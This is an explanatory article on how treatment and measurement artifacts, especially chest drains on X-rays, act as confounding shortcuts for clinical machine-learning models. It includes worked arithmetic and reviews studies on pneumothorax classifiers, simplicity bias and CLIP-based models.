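# Treatment and measurement artifacts in clinical machine-learning data

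## What is a confounding artifact in clinical data?

An artifact in clinical data is any feature that comes from measuring, treating or recording a patient rather than from the illness itself. It is confounding when it correlates so closely with a disease that a model can use it in place of signs of the disease itself. Examples include a tube, an ink mark, a drug's effect on blood pressure and the fact that a doctor ordered a test.

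The standard example comes from chest X-rays. In a pneumothorax, air gets between the lung and the chest wall and the lung collapses. Doctors often let the air out through a tube in the chest wall, called a chest drain, which shows clearly on later X-rays. A model trained on these images can score well by finding the tube, but it then misses the collapse in untreated patients, who have no tube. These are the worst cases to miss, because an untreated pneumothorax can kill, while a drained one is usually harmless. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) noticed the pattern when a radiologist reviewed one such model's mistakes, as they report in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*.

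A model of this sort is a classifier, a program that sorts cases into classes (here "pneumothorax" and "no pneumothorax"), usually by giving each case a score. Training means adjusting the program's internal numbers until its scores agree with the labels, which are the answers attached to a large set of examples. Each label records only whether a pneumothorax is present, not where it appears in the image. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but fails to do so where the model is meant to be used.

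Two measures of a model's success are very common. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that the model scores a random case above a random non-case, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The positive predictive value is the share of the model's alarms that are correct, and it depends heavily on how common the disease is. For example, suppose a model catches 80% of cases and raises a false alarm for 5% of everyone else. If 100 of 1,000 patients are ill, it gives 80 correct alarms and 45 false ones, so its positive predictive value is 0.64. If only 10 of the 1,000 are ill, it gives 8 correct alarms and about 50 false ones, so its positive predictive value is 0.14, although its AUROC is unchanged.

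### Where staff leave their mark

Staff shape clinical data at every step from a patient's arrival at the hospital to the label in the dataset. They suspect a problem, take measurements, treat the patient, and record this in writing. A person or a program then turns the written record into a label.

Selecting only patients with "enough data" can skew a sample toward sicker people. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) studied the records of 10,000 people who had received anesthetic care, using the scale on which anesthesiologists grade general health. Severely ill patients (class 4) had about five times as many days with laboratory results as healthy patients (class 1), and almost seven times as many days with medication orders.

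Physicians' suspicions also shape clinical data. Laboratory testing is never random, as *Testing bias in clinical databases* points out, because physicians test the patients in whom they expect to find something. The order alone is therefore informative. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, studied 272 kinds of laboratory test in 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. For 233 of the tests, the presence of an order was associated with worse or, far less often, better odds of being alive three years later, regardless of the result.

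During a measurement, a technician positions the patient, chooses a machine and may place a marker in the image. Treatment then changes the body or adds hardware to it, and later measurements show the change. Recording practices also affect the data. Agniel and colleagues note that the date beside a diabetes code is when the physician made the diagnosis, not when the disease began. Reimbursement rules may influence which code the clinic enters.

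The label comes last and can be affected by all of this. Software extracted the labels for CheXpert and NIH-CXR14, two large public collections of chest X-rays, from radiologists' written reports (Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues, 2022, *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*). But a radiologist may have known the results of blood tests or other tests that carry more weight than the image. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) raise this problem in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, and they test what a label depends on by asking whether it could have been different if the image had been edited beforehand. A doctor's visual diagnosis of a skin lesion could have been different, but a laboratory's diagnosis from the tissue could not.

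### Measurement marks, treatment traces and decision traces

A measurement mark is an object, ink mark, text or signal disturbance that the person making the measurement adds. The best-known one in imaging is a metal token that X-ray technicians lay at the edge of the field of view. In 2018, John Zech and colleagues found that a pneumonia model had learned to detect this token, as Bell and Wang (2024) recount in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*. Hospitals differed slightly in where technicians placed the token, and they also differed in how many of their patients had pneumonia. In intensive care, a nurse who draws blood through an arterial line (a thin tube in an artery that measures pressure continuously) briefly interrupts the pressure signal. The monitor may still store a number for that moment that is unrelated to the patient's circulation.

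A treatment trace is something that treatment leaves behind, either a visible device, such as a chest drain, or a change in a signal. In intensive care, the trace is typically invisible. For example, norepinephrine, a drug that tightens the blood vessels, raises mean arterial pressure, the average blood pressure over the heartbeat. A mean below 65 mmHg commonly counts as hypotension, or low blood pressure. A patient who reaches 70 mmHg on a heavy dose is much sicker than one who reaches 70 without the drug, but the pressure column holds the same number for both.

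A decision trace is an order, test, note or timing pattern that reveals what clinicians already suspected. On an X-ray it can be the patient's posture. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues list patient position among the known shortcuts in detecting COVID-19, and one plausible reason is that staff X-ray people in bed when they judge them too ill to stand. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* gives an example from intensive care, where researchers saw blood glucose rise and fall over 24 hours in patients' records and took this for a biological rhythm. Later work traced at least part of the pattern to staff sampling the sicker patients more often.

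The three kinds overlap somewhat. For example, a doctor's order for an antibiotic is a decision trace, and once the fever has come down a day later, the lower temperatures on the chart are a treatment trace of the same decision.

### What "confounding" means, and what it does not

In epidemiology, a confounder is, roughly, a common cause of two things. Suppose older patients are more likely both to receive a drug and to die. The drug will look deadly even if it does nothing. The diagram is drug ← age → death, where each arrow runs from cause to effect. Comparing patients of the same age removes the false link between the drug and death.

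The term "confounder" is hard to define more precisely. Traditionally, it meant any variable that precedes the exposure (here the drug) and correlates with both the exposure and the outcome. VanderWeele and Shpitser (2013), in *On the definition of a confounder*, explain that this definition fails because adjusting for some variables that meet it introduces bias where there was none. They propose defining a confounder as a member of a minimal set of pre-exposure variables, where adjusting for the whole set removes the confounding but adjusting for any smaller part of it does not. All six definitions they compare require the variable to come before the exposure, or at least not be an effect of it.

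A chest drain does not fit. If the collapsed lung is the cause under study, the drain comes after it, as a consequence:

- pneumothorax → visible edge of the collapsed lung on the X-ray
- pneumothorax → doctor's decision → drain → visible tube on the X-ray

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call the drain a "non-causal image feature". Neither the drain nor the visible lung edge causes the collapse; both result from it. Diagnosis from images generally infers a cause from its effects, and Castro and colleagues call such tasks "anticausal". The direction of causation alone therefore cannot distinguish the real sign from the artifact here. The drain differs from the lung edge because its presence depends on a human decision. Staff can insert it sooner, later or not at all, and each choice changes its link to the disease while the lung is just as collapsed. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations,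 and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, notes that shortcuts can arise along a simple chain of causes, without a common cause, so dealing with confounders may not deal with every shortcut.

A device can also cause the disease it is associated with. *Scaling Generative Foundation Models for Chest Radiography with Rectified Flow Transformers* (2026) includes a causal graph, drawn with the help of three lung specialists, that has arrows in both directions between pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) and "support devices". A pneumothorax can lead doctors to insert a drain, but placing a catheter in a large central vein can puncture the lung and cause a pneumothorax. Much of the apparent cycle arises because the graph groups these two devices under one heading. If the graph listed them separately, with their insertion times, the cycle would mostly become the sequence catheter → pneumothorax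 → drain.

Other artifacts do involve a common cause. In the metal token example, the hospital affects both the token's position and the share of patients with pneumonia, so the hospital is the confounder and the token is only a visible sign of it.

Selecting which patients to include can also create an artifact, with a different causal structure. Suppose researchers build an archive of X-rays that show a collapsed lung (pneumothorax), a catheter or both. Every patient in the archive without a catheter has a collapsed lung, so the absence of a catheter perfectly predicts the disease there, even if the two are unrelated across the whole hospital. The diagram is pneumothorax → inclusion in the archive ← catheter. Castro and colleagues call the middle term a collider. Looking only at the included patients creates the false link.

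Machine-learning papers mostly ignore these differences. *Chest X-ray Image Classification* (2023) uses "confounding feature" for letters and medical devices on the film, and *Statistical quantification of confounding bias in predictive modelling* (2021) counts patients' movement during brain scans as a source of "confounding bias". *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) describes a training set as having "perfect confounding" because every X-ray with a pneumothorax also shows a drain and no other X-ray does. Müller and Berens (2026) use both senses in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*. Their diagram shows the confounder as a common cause of two labels, but in their experiment on fluid around the lungs, they call one of the two labels, the patient's sex, the confounder.

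Some researchers want to restore the causal meaning of "confounding". *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) warns that imprecise use makes models harder to interpret, and the 2024 survey recommends saying "shortcut" when that is the intended meaning. This advice is sensible because confounding in the causal sense can be addressed by measuring the common cause and adjusting for it, but there is no obvious equivalent when the problematic feature is an effect of the disease. Still, readers will usually encounter the loose sense, which is also the sense used in "confounding artifact".

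### Noise, leakage and real signs

An artifact is connected with the label, so it can raise a model's test score, whereas random noise makes the model worse everywhere. Movement that blurs brain scans at random is noise, but if patients with dementia move more than healthy volunteers do, the blur helps to predict dementia. Agniel and colleagues object to calling the effects of hospital routine "noise", and their white blood cell data support the objection. Doctors seldom order blood tests at 4 am for people who are well, so the time of a test is related to survival. Among patients with a normal count at 4 am, 85.4% were alive three years later, compared with 93.0% of those with an abnormally low count at 4 pm and 91.4% of those with an abnormally high count at 4 pm.

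Leakage is the use of information that would not be available when the prediction is made. A model has leakage if it "predicts" a complication from the discharge code or from a note written the following day. The chest drain is not leakage, because it is already on the film when the model reads it. Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction for hospital records in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*. When a worried doctor orders a lactate test, which can show that tissues are short of oxygen, the order is in the system a moment later. A model can legitimately use it, and checking the time stamps would reveal no problem. But the model is then using the doctor's worry as an input, which is missing for any patient no doctor has worried about yet.

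A legitimate clinical sign is an effect of the disease itself on the body, like the displaced lung edge. A single row of laboratory data can contain both a sign and artifacts. The white cell count is a sign, but the fact that a count exists and the time recorded for it are decision traces.

### Why the intended use decides

Whether a given artifact is a shortcut depends on what the model is for. A hospital counting last year's pneumothorax patients can use a program that looks for chest drains, since a drain is good evidence that a doctor diagnosed a pneumothorax. A program that checks whether the drain is positioned correctly has to find it. But for a program meant to detect untreated pneumothorax in the emergency department's queue, the same feature is a dangerous shortcut. The 2024 survey accordingly defines a correlation as spurious only relative to a task and the features that ought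 to solve it.

Bell and Wang reviewed the machine-learning literature to see how researchers decide in practice which correlations a model should use. Very few of the papers they analyzed relied on a formal causal definition. Instead, they found four working standards: a model should use correlations that are relevant to the task, that hold up on new data, that a human would use, or that do no social harm. These standards can conflict. Radiologists notice chest drains, so a model that relies on them meets the human-use standard, and it may also hold up on new data from any hospital that drains its patients promptly. But it fails on relevance if the task is to find untreated disease, and on harm if patients go home with a collapsed lung because the model missed it.

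Once somebody has written down a model's intended use, whether a feature is a shortcut becomes a mostly factual question about which patients the model will assess, when, and whether the feature will be available then. Yang and colleagues ask developers to name the clinical stage first and then check whether the important inputs exist at that stage. By their standard, a model that relies on test orders and consultations may be a fair tool for ranking patients whom the clinical team is already investigating. To claim that it can warn the team before anyone suspects trouble, developers need separate evidence from patients for whom nobody has yet ordered anything.

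## How does a model come to detect the treatment instead of the disease?

Most models learn by empirical risk minimization (ERM). The developer picks a loss, a number that measures how wrong an answer is, and an optimization program adjusts the model to minimize the average loss over the training examples. For a yes-or-no label, the usual loss is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the correct answer. If a patient has a pneumothorax, predicting a 90% chance of pneumothorax gives a loss of 0.11, and predicting a 2% chance gives a loss of 3.9.

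Empirical risk minimization (ERM) trains a model to lower its average loss, regardless of why a feature predicts the label. The model can do this by using a displaced lung edge, or a tube that a doctor inserted after seeing that edge on an earlier film. Yang and colleagues make the same point about hospital records, where ERM does not separate clues to the patient's condition from clues to what clinicians already think. A developer who wants a model to rely only on the lung has to add that constraint in some other way.

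### A worked example

Suppose an archive holds 10,000 chest radiographs, and 1,000 of them show a pneumothorax. A drain is visible in 800 of those 1,000 and in 90 of the other 9,000.

| | Pneumothorax | No pneumothorax | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drain visible | 800 | 90 | 890 |
| No drain visible | 200 | 8,910 | 9,110 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

A model that detects only drains flags 800 of the 1,000 cases, a sensitivity of 0.80, and correctly leaves 8,910 of the 9,000 non-cases unflagged, a specificity of 0.99. Its AUROC is the probability that it scores a randomly chosen case above a randomly chosen non-case, with ties counted as half. The case has a drain and the non-case doesn't with probability 0.80 × 0.99 = 0.792. They tie, because both or neither have a drain, with probability 0.206. The AUROC is therefore 0.792 + 0.103 = 0.895, which looks good even though the model misses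 all 200 untreated cases.

The chance of disease is 90% (800/890) with a drain and 2.2% (200/9,110) without one. A model that predicts only these two probabilities has an average loss of 0.125, compared with 0.325 for a model that predicts the overall rate of 10% for everyone. Detecting drains therefore removes about three-fifths of the loss without any information about the lungs.

Learning the lung edge could still reduce the loss, because the 200 untreated patients make up 2% of the images but about 61% of the remaining loss. But learning the drain has weakened the training signal for everything else. With this loss, each image corrects the model's score in proportion to the gap between the model's prediction and the truth. When the model predicts 10% for everyone, each case has a gap of 0.9, so the 1,000 cases contribute 900 in total. Once the model has learned the drain, each of the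 800 drained cases has a gap of only 0.1, and the total for all 1,000 falls to about 277. The lung edge is as informative as before, but less than a third of the original correction remains for learning it.

### How lung evidence and drain evidence add

Real models see the whole film, so they can use both clues. The arithmetic is easiest in log-odds. The odds of disease are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that. If the lung's appearance and the drain are independent among patients with the disease, and also among patients without it, then:

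log-odds(disease given lung and drain) = log-odds(disease given lung) + log-odds(disease given drain) − log-odds(disease)

*Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) derives this formula for any two features that meet the condition. The formula holds only roughly on real films, because a working drain lets the lung re-expand, so drained cases tend to show less collapse.

In the archive, the odds of disease start at 1 to 9, a log-odds of −2.20. Drains appear in 80% of cases and 1% of non-cases, so seeing one multiplies the odds by 80, which adds 4.38 to the log-odds. Drains are absent in 20% of cases and 99% of non-cases, so seeing none divides the odds by about 5, which subtracts 1.60.

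Suppose an untreated patient has a faint lung edge, and this appearance is 20 times as common in people with a pneumothorax as in people without one. It adds 3.00 to the log-odds. From the lung alone, the log-odds are −2.20 + 3.00 = 0.80, a probability of 69%. The absence of a drain lowers them to −0.80, or 31%. If the alarm threshold is 50%, the model misses this patient even though it read the lung correctly. The same lung with a drain would score 99%.

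For a patient drawn at random from the archive, 31% is the right answer, because few of the undrained patients there have the disease. It is wrong when the hospital uses the model on first films in the emergency department, taken before any treatment. There, a missing drain carries no information about whether the patient has the disease, and if the disease is as common as in the archive, the right answer is 69%.

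The model subtracts the same 1.60 from every undrained patient's score, so it can still rank those patients correctly among themselves. The subtraction causes errors when the alarm threshold is fixed or when drained and undrained patients are ranked together. A patient with a drain but no pneumothorax starts with odds nearly 400 times as high as an undrained patient with a pneumothorax.

Kina and Petersen (2026) observed this pattern in trained models in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*. They argue that ordinary training fits the scores of each group, drained and undrained, to that group's own rate of disease in the training data. When they compared undrained cases with drained non-cases, a standard network had an AUROC of 0.23, far worse than chance. Rescaling the two groups' scores to a common rate of disease raised it to 0.73, so the network had learned something about the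 lungs too. Their test set had only 100 images.

There is also evidence that trained networks add the two clues together. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) examined a network that classifies birds as waterbirds or landbirds from photographs in which the background usually matches the bird. The network's score for a whole picture was close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone.

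### Why the tube is easier to learn than the lung edge

The calculation so far assumes that the model weights each clue by its statistical value. Neural networks often give simple features too much weight, a tendency known as simplicity bias. A chest drain is dense, has sharp parallel sides and looks much the same in every patient. The edge of a collapsed lung can be a very thin line that runs along the ribs and resembles a fold of skin. Developers also shrink X-rays before training, sometimes to 128 pixels a side, which may erase the thin line but leave the drain visible.

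Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a feature's availability, meaning how easily a network can extract it, from how well it predicts the label. In one experiment, each image held a circle and a square, and the color of each shape helped predict the class. When the circle covered more pixels, a standard image network relied too heavily on its color, even where the square's color was the better predictor. They also proved that networks with one layer of ReLU units (a common nonlinear building block) rely more on the more available of two equally predictive features. The proof covers very wide networks, uses an approximation to the ReLU and assumes little variation within each class.

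The bias toward simple features can be extreme. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measured a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a boundary based on it needs to separate the classes. They proved that a network with one hidden layer relied almost entirely on a one-piece feature and neglected a two-piece feature, though both predicted the label perfectly. The theorem applies to one synthetic dataset, a particular loss and a particular way of starting the training. In experiments on larger networks, they stacked a handwritten digit on top of a photograph of a car or truck. The networks used only the digit, although one of them could classify the photographs alone with 95.4% accuracy. In another test, networks relied on a simple feature that predicted the label correctly 95% of the time and ignored more complex features that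 always did. Shah and colleagues conjecture that the results extend to other data.

Chest drains are a milder case, because a fifth of the pneumothorax patients in the example have no drain. *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023) reports that networks do not entirely ignore complex features when a simple feature predicts the label for only some subgroups. This agrees with Kina and Petersen's finding that the model retains some information about the lung.

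A network can also memorize the exceptions to a shortcut. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, trained a simple linear model on 1,000 examples of 300 numbers each. One number determined the label perfectly. Another was ten times as large and agreed with the label 90% of the time, and the rest were random noise. The model classified every training example correctly, but it scored below 40% on new data in which the large number usually disagreed with the label. It had used the large number as a shortcut for most training examples and used the noise to fit the others.

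Puli and colleagues trace this to the known tendency of such training to end up close to the smallest weights that classify every example by a set margin. A feature with large values needs only a small weight. Their theorem applies when the shortcut fails on fewer than a tenth of the examples, the shortcut signal is large enough, and the input has enough dimensions. In the archive, predicting from the drain alone is wrong for 290 of 10,000 films, or 2.9%. The theorem covers only linear models and equally common classes, so it does not establish what an X-ray network will do. But it shows how a network could reach a very low training loss without learning the lung edge, by fitting the 200 untreated patients through some incidental detail of each film.

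Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, dispute that margins are the whole cause. They proved that linear networks learn the features shared by the largest clusters of examples fastest, and that these features keep more influence after training, even with a penalty on large margins. Their experiments on a deeper image network gave similar results. The effect of cluster size in their proof depends on variation within the clusters and disappears when that variation is very small. Hermann and colleagues assume very small variation, which may explain why they, by contrast, found linear models almost free of bias.

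Most of this theory concerns artificial data, but in *Beyond Distribution Shift*, Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023) also tested it on real images of chest drains. They argue that a spurious feature does harm only if it is easier to learn than the real sign. They measure ease by the number of network layers needed before the answer for an image settles. The answer settled after an average of 53 layers with pneumothorax cases that all had drains, and 75 with cases that had none.

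However, depth is an imperfect gauge, because a feature can be easy to learn without being visible to the first few layers. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) examined an existing network trained on X-rays and reports, and found signs that the network relied on chest drains only in its later layers. The evidence is weak on this point, since confidence rose in the same layers for cases without a drain, and some of the drain labels were wrong.

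### What decides the size of the effect

The more strongly drains correlate with the disease in the training data, the more the model lowers its estimate for a patient without one. The table shows this effect for the untreated patient with the faint lung edge, whose probability of disease from the lung alone is 69%. The share of training cases with a drain varies, while the share of non-cases with one stays at 1%.

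| Training cases with a drain | A missing drain divides the odds by | Model's answer for the untreated patient |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (no correlation) | 1 | 69% |
| 50% | 2 | 53% |
| 80% | 5 | 31% |
| 95% | 20 | 10% |

Müller and Berens likewise found that reliance on shortcuts varied with the strength of the correlation in the training data.

A missing drain affects the model's answer more when the collapsed lung is hard to see. If the collapse is so obvious that the lung's appearance is 1,000 times as common with the disease as without it, the missing drain lowers the model's estimated probability of a collapsed lung only from 99% to 96%. If the appearance is just 5 times as common, the estimate falls from 36% to 10%. This most harms patients with subtle signs, for whom a second reader would be most useful.

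The amount of data a network needs before it learns the real sign of a disease depends partly on how much easier the shortcut is to learn. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as describing the training labels in as few bits as possible. The total is the number of bits needed to describe the model plus the number needed to correct its errors on each example. A simple model gives the smaller total on small datasets, but a complicated, more accurate model does better once there are enough examples that the bits it saves on corrections outnumber the extra bits needed to describe it.

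In the archive, a drain detector uses about 0.18 more bits per film than a perfect reader of lungs. If the perfect reader took 10,000 more bits to describe (an invented figure), it would give the shorter total description only beyond about 55,000 films. In tests on colored digits with planted shortcuts, the dataset sizes at which networks switched features correlated at 0.976 with the theory's predictions. The theory assumes that a model uses one feature at a time, whereas real networks blend them. It also predicts that more data can do harm when a complicated shortcut predicts the training labels better than the real sign does, because with enough data the model would learn the shortcut.

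The last factor is the share of cases still untreated where the hospital uses the model. For the pure drain detector, sensitivity equals the share of cases that already have a drain. On a surgical ward where 95% of them do, it would be 0.95. If only 20% do, and 1% of patients without a pneumothorax have a drain for some other reason, sensitivity falls to 0.20 and the AUROC to 0.595. Among emergency patients whose pneumothorax nobody has yet found, sensitivity is zero and, with the same 1%, the AUROC is 0.495, slightly worse than chance.

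## What do chest drains show about X-ray models for collapsed lung?

Doctors treat a pneumothorax (collapsed lung) by watching it, inserting a chest drain or operating. A small one often heals by itself, but a large one, or one that makes breathing difficult, usually needs a drain, which removes the air around the lung over hours or days. Meanwhile, staff take more X-rays to check where the drain lies and whether the lung has expanded again. The hospital's archive may therefore hold one X-ray of a patient without a drain and several with one.

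NIH-CXR14, the public collection in which researchers have studied this problem most, contains 112,120 films of only 30,805 patients. One film that Pedersen and colleagues looked at is numbered 121 in its patient's series. Each follow-up film has its own written report, and a radiologist who knows why the tube is there will often mention the pneumothorax again, even if little air is left. Software that extracts labels from reports then marks the film as positive. Cheplygina (2023), in *Augmenting Chest X-ray Datasets with Non-Expert Annotations*, warns that such labels may not match what the image shows. Conversely, Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues (2021), in *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs*, note that a film with a drain may count as negative although some air remains, because that air is invisible on the film.

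Drains are therefore strongly correlated with positive labels. In *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation* (2022), Rudolph, Schachtner and colleagues found a drain in 73% of films from a Munich hospital that showed a pneumothorax on one side, and in 13% of those that showed no pneumothorax. All the films were supine, meaning the patient was lying on their back.

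### The first measurement

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tested a public copy of CheXNet, a 2017 network that scores a film for 14 diseases, on NIH-CXR14. Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist, then recorded whether each pneumothorax film in the test set showed a drain. Eighty percent did, the same share as in the worked example above.

The model's AUROC was 0.87 for all pneumothorax cases, close to what CheXNet's developers reported. It was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for those without. At a threshold where the model wrongly flagged half of the films without a pneumothorax, it missed 1% of the cases with a drain and 15% of those without.

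The positive predictive value was 0.90 with drains and 0.60 without, but this difference is weaker evidence because there were four times as many drained cases as undrained ones. Even if the model had detected both equally well, with the same false alarms, the smaller number of undrained cases alone would have lowered the value from 0.90 to about 0.69.

The three AUROCs are also slightly inconsistent. If all three comparisons used the same films without pneumothorax, the overall AUROC must equal the average of the other two, weighted by each group's share of cases. With 80% of cases drained, that average is 0.91. An overall AUROC of 0.87 would imply a share nearer 60%. Either the comparisons used different negative films or the share was lower than 80%. The gap between the two groups is too wide for this inconsistency to overturn the finding, but the gap's exact size is less certain than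 its frequent citation suggests.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues called the general problem hidden stratification. A label such as "lung cancer" covers several kinds of tumor that look different and have different consequences for the patient. If nobody has labeled the kinds separately, a model can fail badly on one of them while the overall score, which mostly reflects the largest group, stays high. They expected models to do worse on groups that are rare, badly labeled, hard to see, or missing a shortcut that the other cases have.

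They found examples of these in other X-ray collections too. A network for hip fractures detected 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones. Another network, which sorted bone and joint films into normal and abnormal, had an AUROC of 0.98 for films with metal implants and 0.76 for degenerative joint disease, even though implants made up 11% of the abnormal films and degenerative joint disease 43%. Metal is dense and sharply outlined, so the network could detect it well from few examples. Undrained pneumothorax is the smaller group, can be hard to see, and lacks the tube. Any of these three disadvantages could lower the AUROC, so it is a dramatic example of hidden stratification but a difficult one to interpret.

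### Repeating the test on other films

The gap also appears when software, rather than one radiologist, labels the drains. Murali and colleagues used software to search the reports of another archive, MIMIC-CXR, for terms such as "pigtail catheter" and "chest tube". They trained a drain detector on the resulting labels and ran it on the NIH films. With the detector's labels, they closely reproduced the original result.

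Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues also changed the training data. They trained only on CheXpert, a collection of 224,314 films from Stanford, and tested on both CheXpert and NIH-CXR14. Two data science students with no experience in medical imaging labeled the CheXpert drains. They worked independently, discussed their disagreements, discarded films they could not agree on, and continued until they had 300 pneumothorax films with a drain. For the NIH films, the team used Oakden-Rayner's labels, which the students never saw.

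Each test set had 300 films with a pneumothorax and 300 without. All the pneumothorax patients had drains in one set, half did in another, and none did in the third. The team trained each model on three random samples of CheXpert to see how much the results varied. The table gives average AUROCs for the smallest and largest training sets.

| Training films | Test collection | Half with drains | All with drains | None with drains |
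|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | CheXpert | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 24,000 | CheXpert | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| 4,000 | NIH-CXR14 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| 24,000 | NIH-CXR14 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.66 |

The models did better on drained cases than on undrained ones at every training size and in both collections. Training on six times as much data raised all the scores but narrowed the gap only slightly. The gap was about twice as wide on the NIH films, which came from a hospital that was not in the training data. This may be because a drain looks much the same at any hospital, while the rest of the image varies with the machines and the patients.

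The absolute scores did not replicate. The best CheXpert result with drains was 0.85, compared with 0.94 in the original study. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues attribute the lower score to averaging over several training samples, since a single estimate can be too optimistic. But an average is not usually so far below a typical single run, and the small training sets probably contributed. In an abstract, *Shortcuts in Public Medical Image Datasets*, Jiménez-Sánchez, Skovdal and colleagues describe their earlier model, which scored 0.93 overall, 0.96 with drains and 0.89 without. The gap of 0.07 between its scores with and without drains is much smaller than the original study's 0.17.

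Two other results complicate the interpretation. AUROCs were higher for female patients, whereas two earlier studies had found them lower, though under different test conditions. In a two-dimensional map of how the network represented the films, pneumothorax films with and without drains overlapped, and both were clearly separate from the other films. A network that detected only drains would be very unlikely to produce this map, which fits better with the mixture of lung and drain evidence described above.

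In this design, none of the films without a pneumothorax had a drain, so the test could show missed cases but not whether drains cause false positives.

### Models trained on images and text together

Since about 2021, many developers have started from networks already trained on large, broad collections of data. A common training method, CLIP (contrastive language-image pre-training), shows a network images together with text and adjusts it until the numbers that represent an image are close to those that represent its own text. For chest X-rays, the text is usually the radiologist's report. These reports could teach the network more about the lung than a yes-or-no label does, but they also mention the drain when a patient has one.

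In *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025) tested six CLIP-based models without training them further. For each film, they checked whether the model's representation was closer to the phrase "Chest Pneumothorax" or to "Chest No Findings". They compared two groups of NIH films, one in which every pneumothorax patient had a drain and one in which none did. Five of the six models scored higher with drains, by 0.09 to 0.30 on an adjusted area under the precision-recall curve, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This measure summarizes what share of a model's alarms are correct as it catches more of the cases. The exception, CXR-CLIP, is not reassuring, because it had little ability to detect pneumothorax in the first place, with an AUROC of 0.45 on another collection.

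MedCLIP, one of the five, uses medical terms to judge how similar an image and a text should be, so it can also learn from images that have no report. In August 2026, Pedersen and colleagues published a closer examination of its image network. They kept the network's parameters fixed and attached 17 linear probes, one after each of its 16 blocks of layers and one at the end. A linear probe is a simple classifier that makes its prediction from a weighted sum of a layer's outputs. If a probe can predict the disease, the outputs at that depth already contain information about it in a form that a weighted sum can use.

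The final probe had an AUROC of 0.839 for pneumothorax on the NIH films, with 0.840 for films with drains and 0.812 for those without. This gap of 0.03 is far smaller than the 0.17 in the original study, but the two gaps probably do not measure the same thing. Pedersen and colleagues appear to have split the films without pneumothorax by drain status too, so films with both a drain and pneumothorax were compared only with other films that had drains. When every film in a group shows a drain, the drain cannot help a model tell which patients have pneumothorax. A model could therefore rely heavily on drains and still show a small gap in this test, so the result may not mean that broad training has nearly solved the problem.

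The drain labels were also poor. People had labeled the pneumothorax films, but a program labeled the rest and found a drain in 46% of them. This is hard to believe when the figure in Munich was 13%, even though all the patients there were lying down and many were critically ill. The program also missed drains, and three of the five films that the researchers inspected had a drain but were labeled "no drain".

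The late rise in the probes' confidence does not settle the matter either. Confidence here is the distance of the predicted probability from 0.5. After the 13th block, it rose to between 0.35 and 0.41 for films with a pneumothorax, drained or not, and stayed below 0.25 for the others. Among films without a pneumothorax, confidence was higher for those with a drain. The drain may have pushed the probe toward a false positive, but the measure ignores direction, so the probe may equally have given these films a lower probability of pneumothorax.

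In the same study, Pedersen and colleagues looked for traces of the X-ray machine in PadChest, a Spanish collection with films from two makes of scanner. For pneumothorax, the network's confidence jumped as early as the third block, where earlier experiments had found shortcuts spread across the whole image, such as scanner noise. However, only 4 of the 82 pneumothorax films in the test set came from one of the scanners, and films from that scanner also have a letter "R" in the corner. The researchers do not claim to know whether the network used scanner noise or the letter. For an enlarged heart, they found no pattern typical of a shortcut.

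In *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model*, Zhao, Cornejo Merodio and colleagues (2026) had a clinician instruct a coding agent, Claude Opus 4.6, to build a pneumothorax model that would not depend on drains. They compared it with two broadly trained models, MedSigLIP, which covers medical images in general, and CLEAR, a chest X-ray model known for resisting shortcuts. On films without drains, the purpose-built model clearly outperformed MedSigLIP and had about the same AUROC as CLEAR. It usually depended less on drains than either model.

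So broad pretraining has not removed the problem. Whether it has reduced the problem is unclear, because none of these studies measured the gap in otherwise identical models with and without such pretraining. The result for CLEAR suggests that how developers train a model matters more than how much data they use.

### The drain or the size of the collapse?

Doctors drain large collapses and often leave small ones alone, so films with a drain may be easier to read regardless of the tube. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues acknowledge that radiologists often miss small untreated collapses, and that this may have exaggerated the gap in AUROC between drained and undrained patients. But a working drain shrinks the collapse, which would make drained films harder to read. The gap alone doesn't show which of these effects dominates, or whether the model used the tube at all.

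For the Munich films, two medical students measured the size of the collapse as the widest gap between the lung and the chest wall, and a radiology resident reviewed the doubtful cases. Drains were about equally common at every size, appearing in 72% of the cases with a gap below 1 cm, 76% of those between 1 and 2 cm, and 72% of those above 2 cm. In this archive, at least, size could not explain why a model does better on drained patients.

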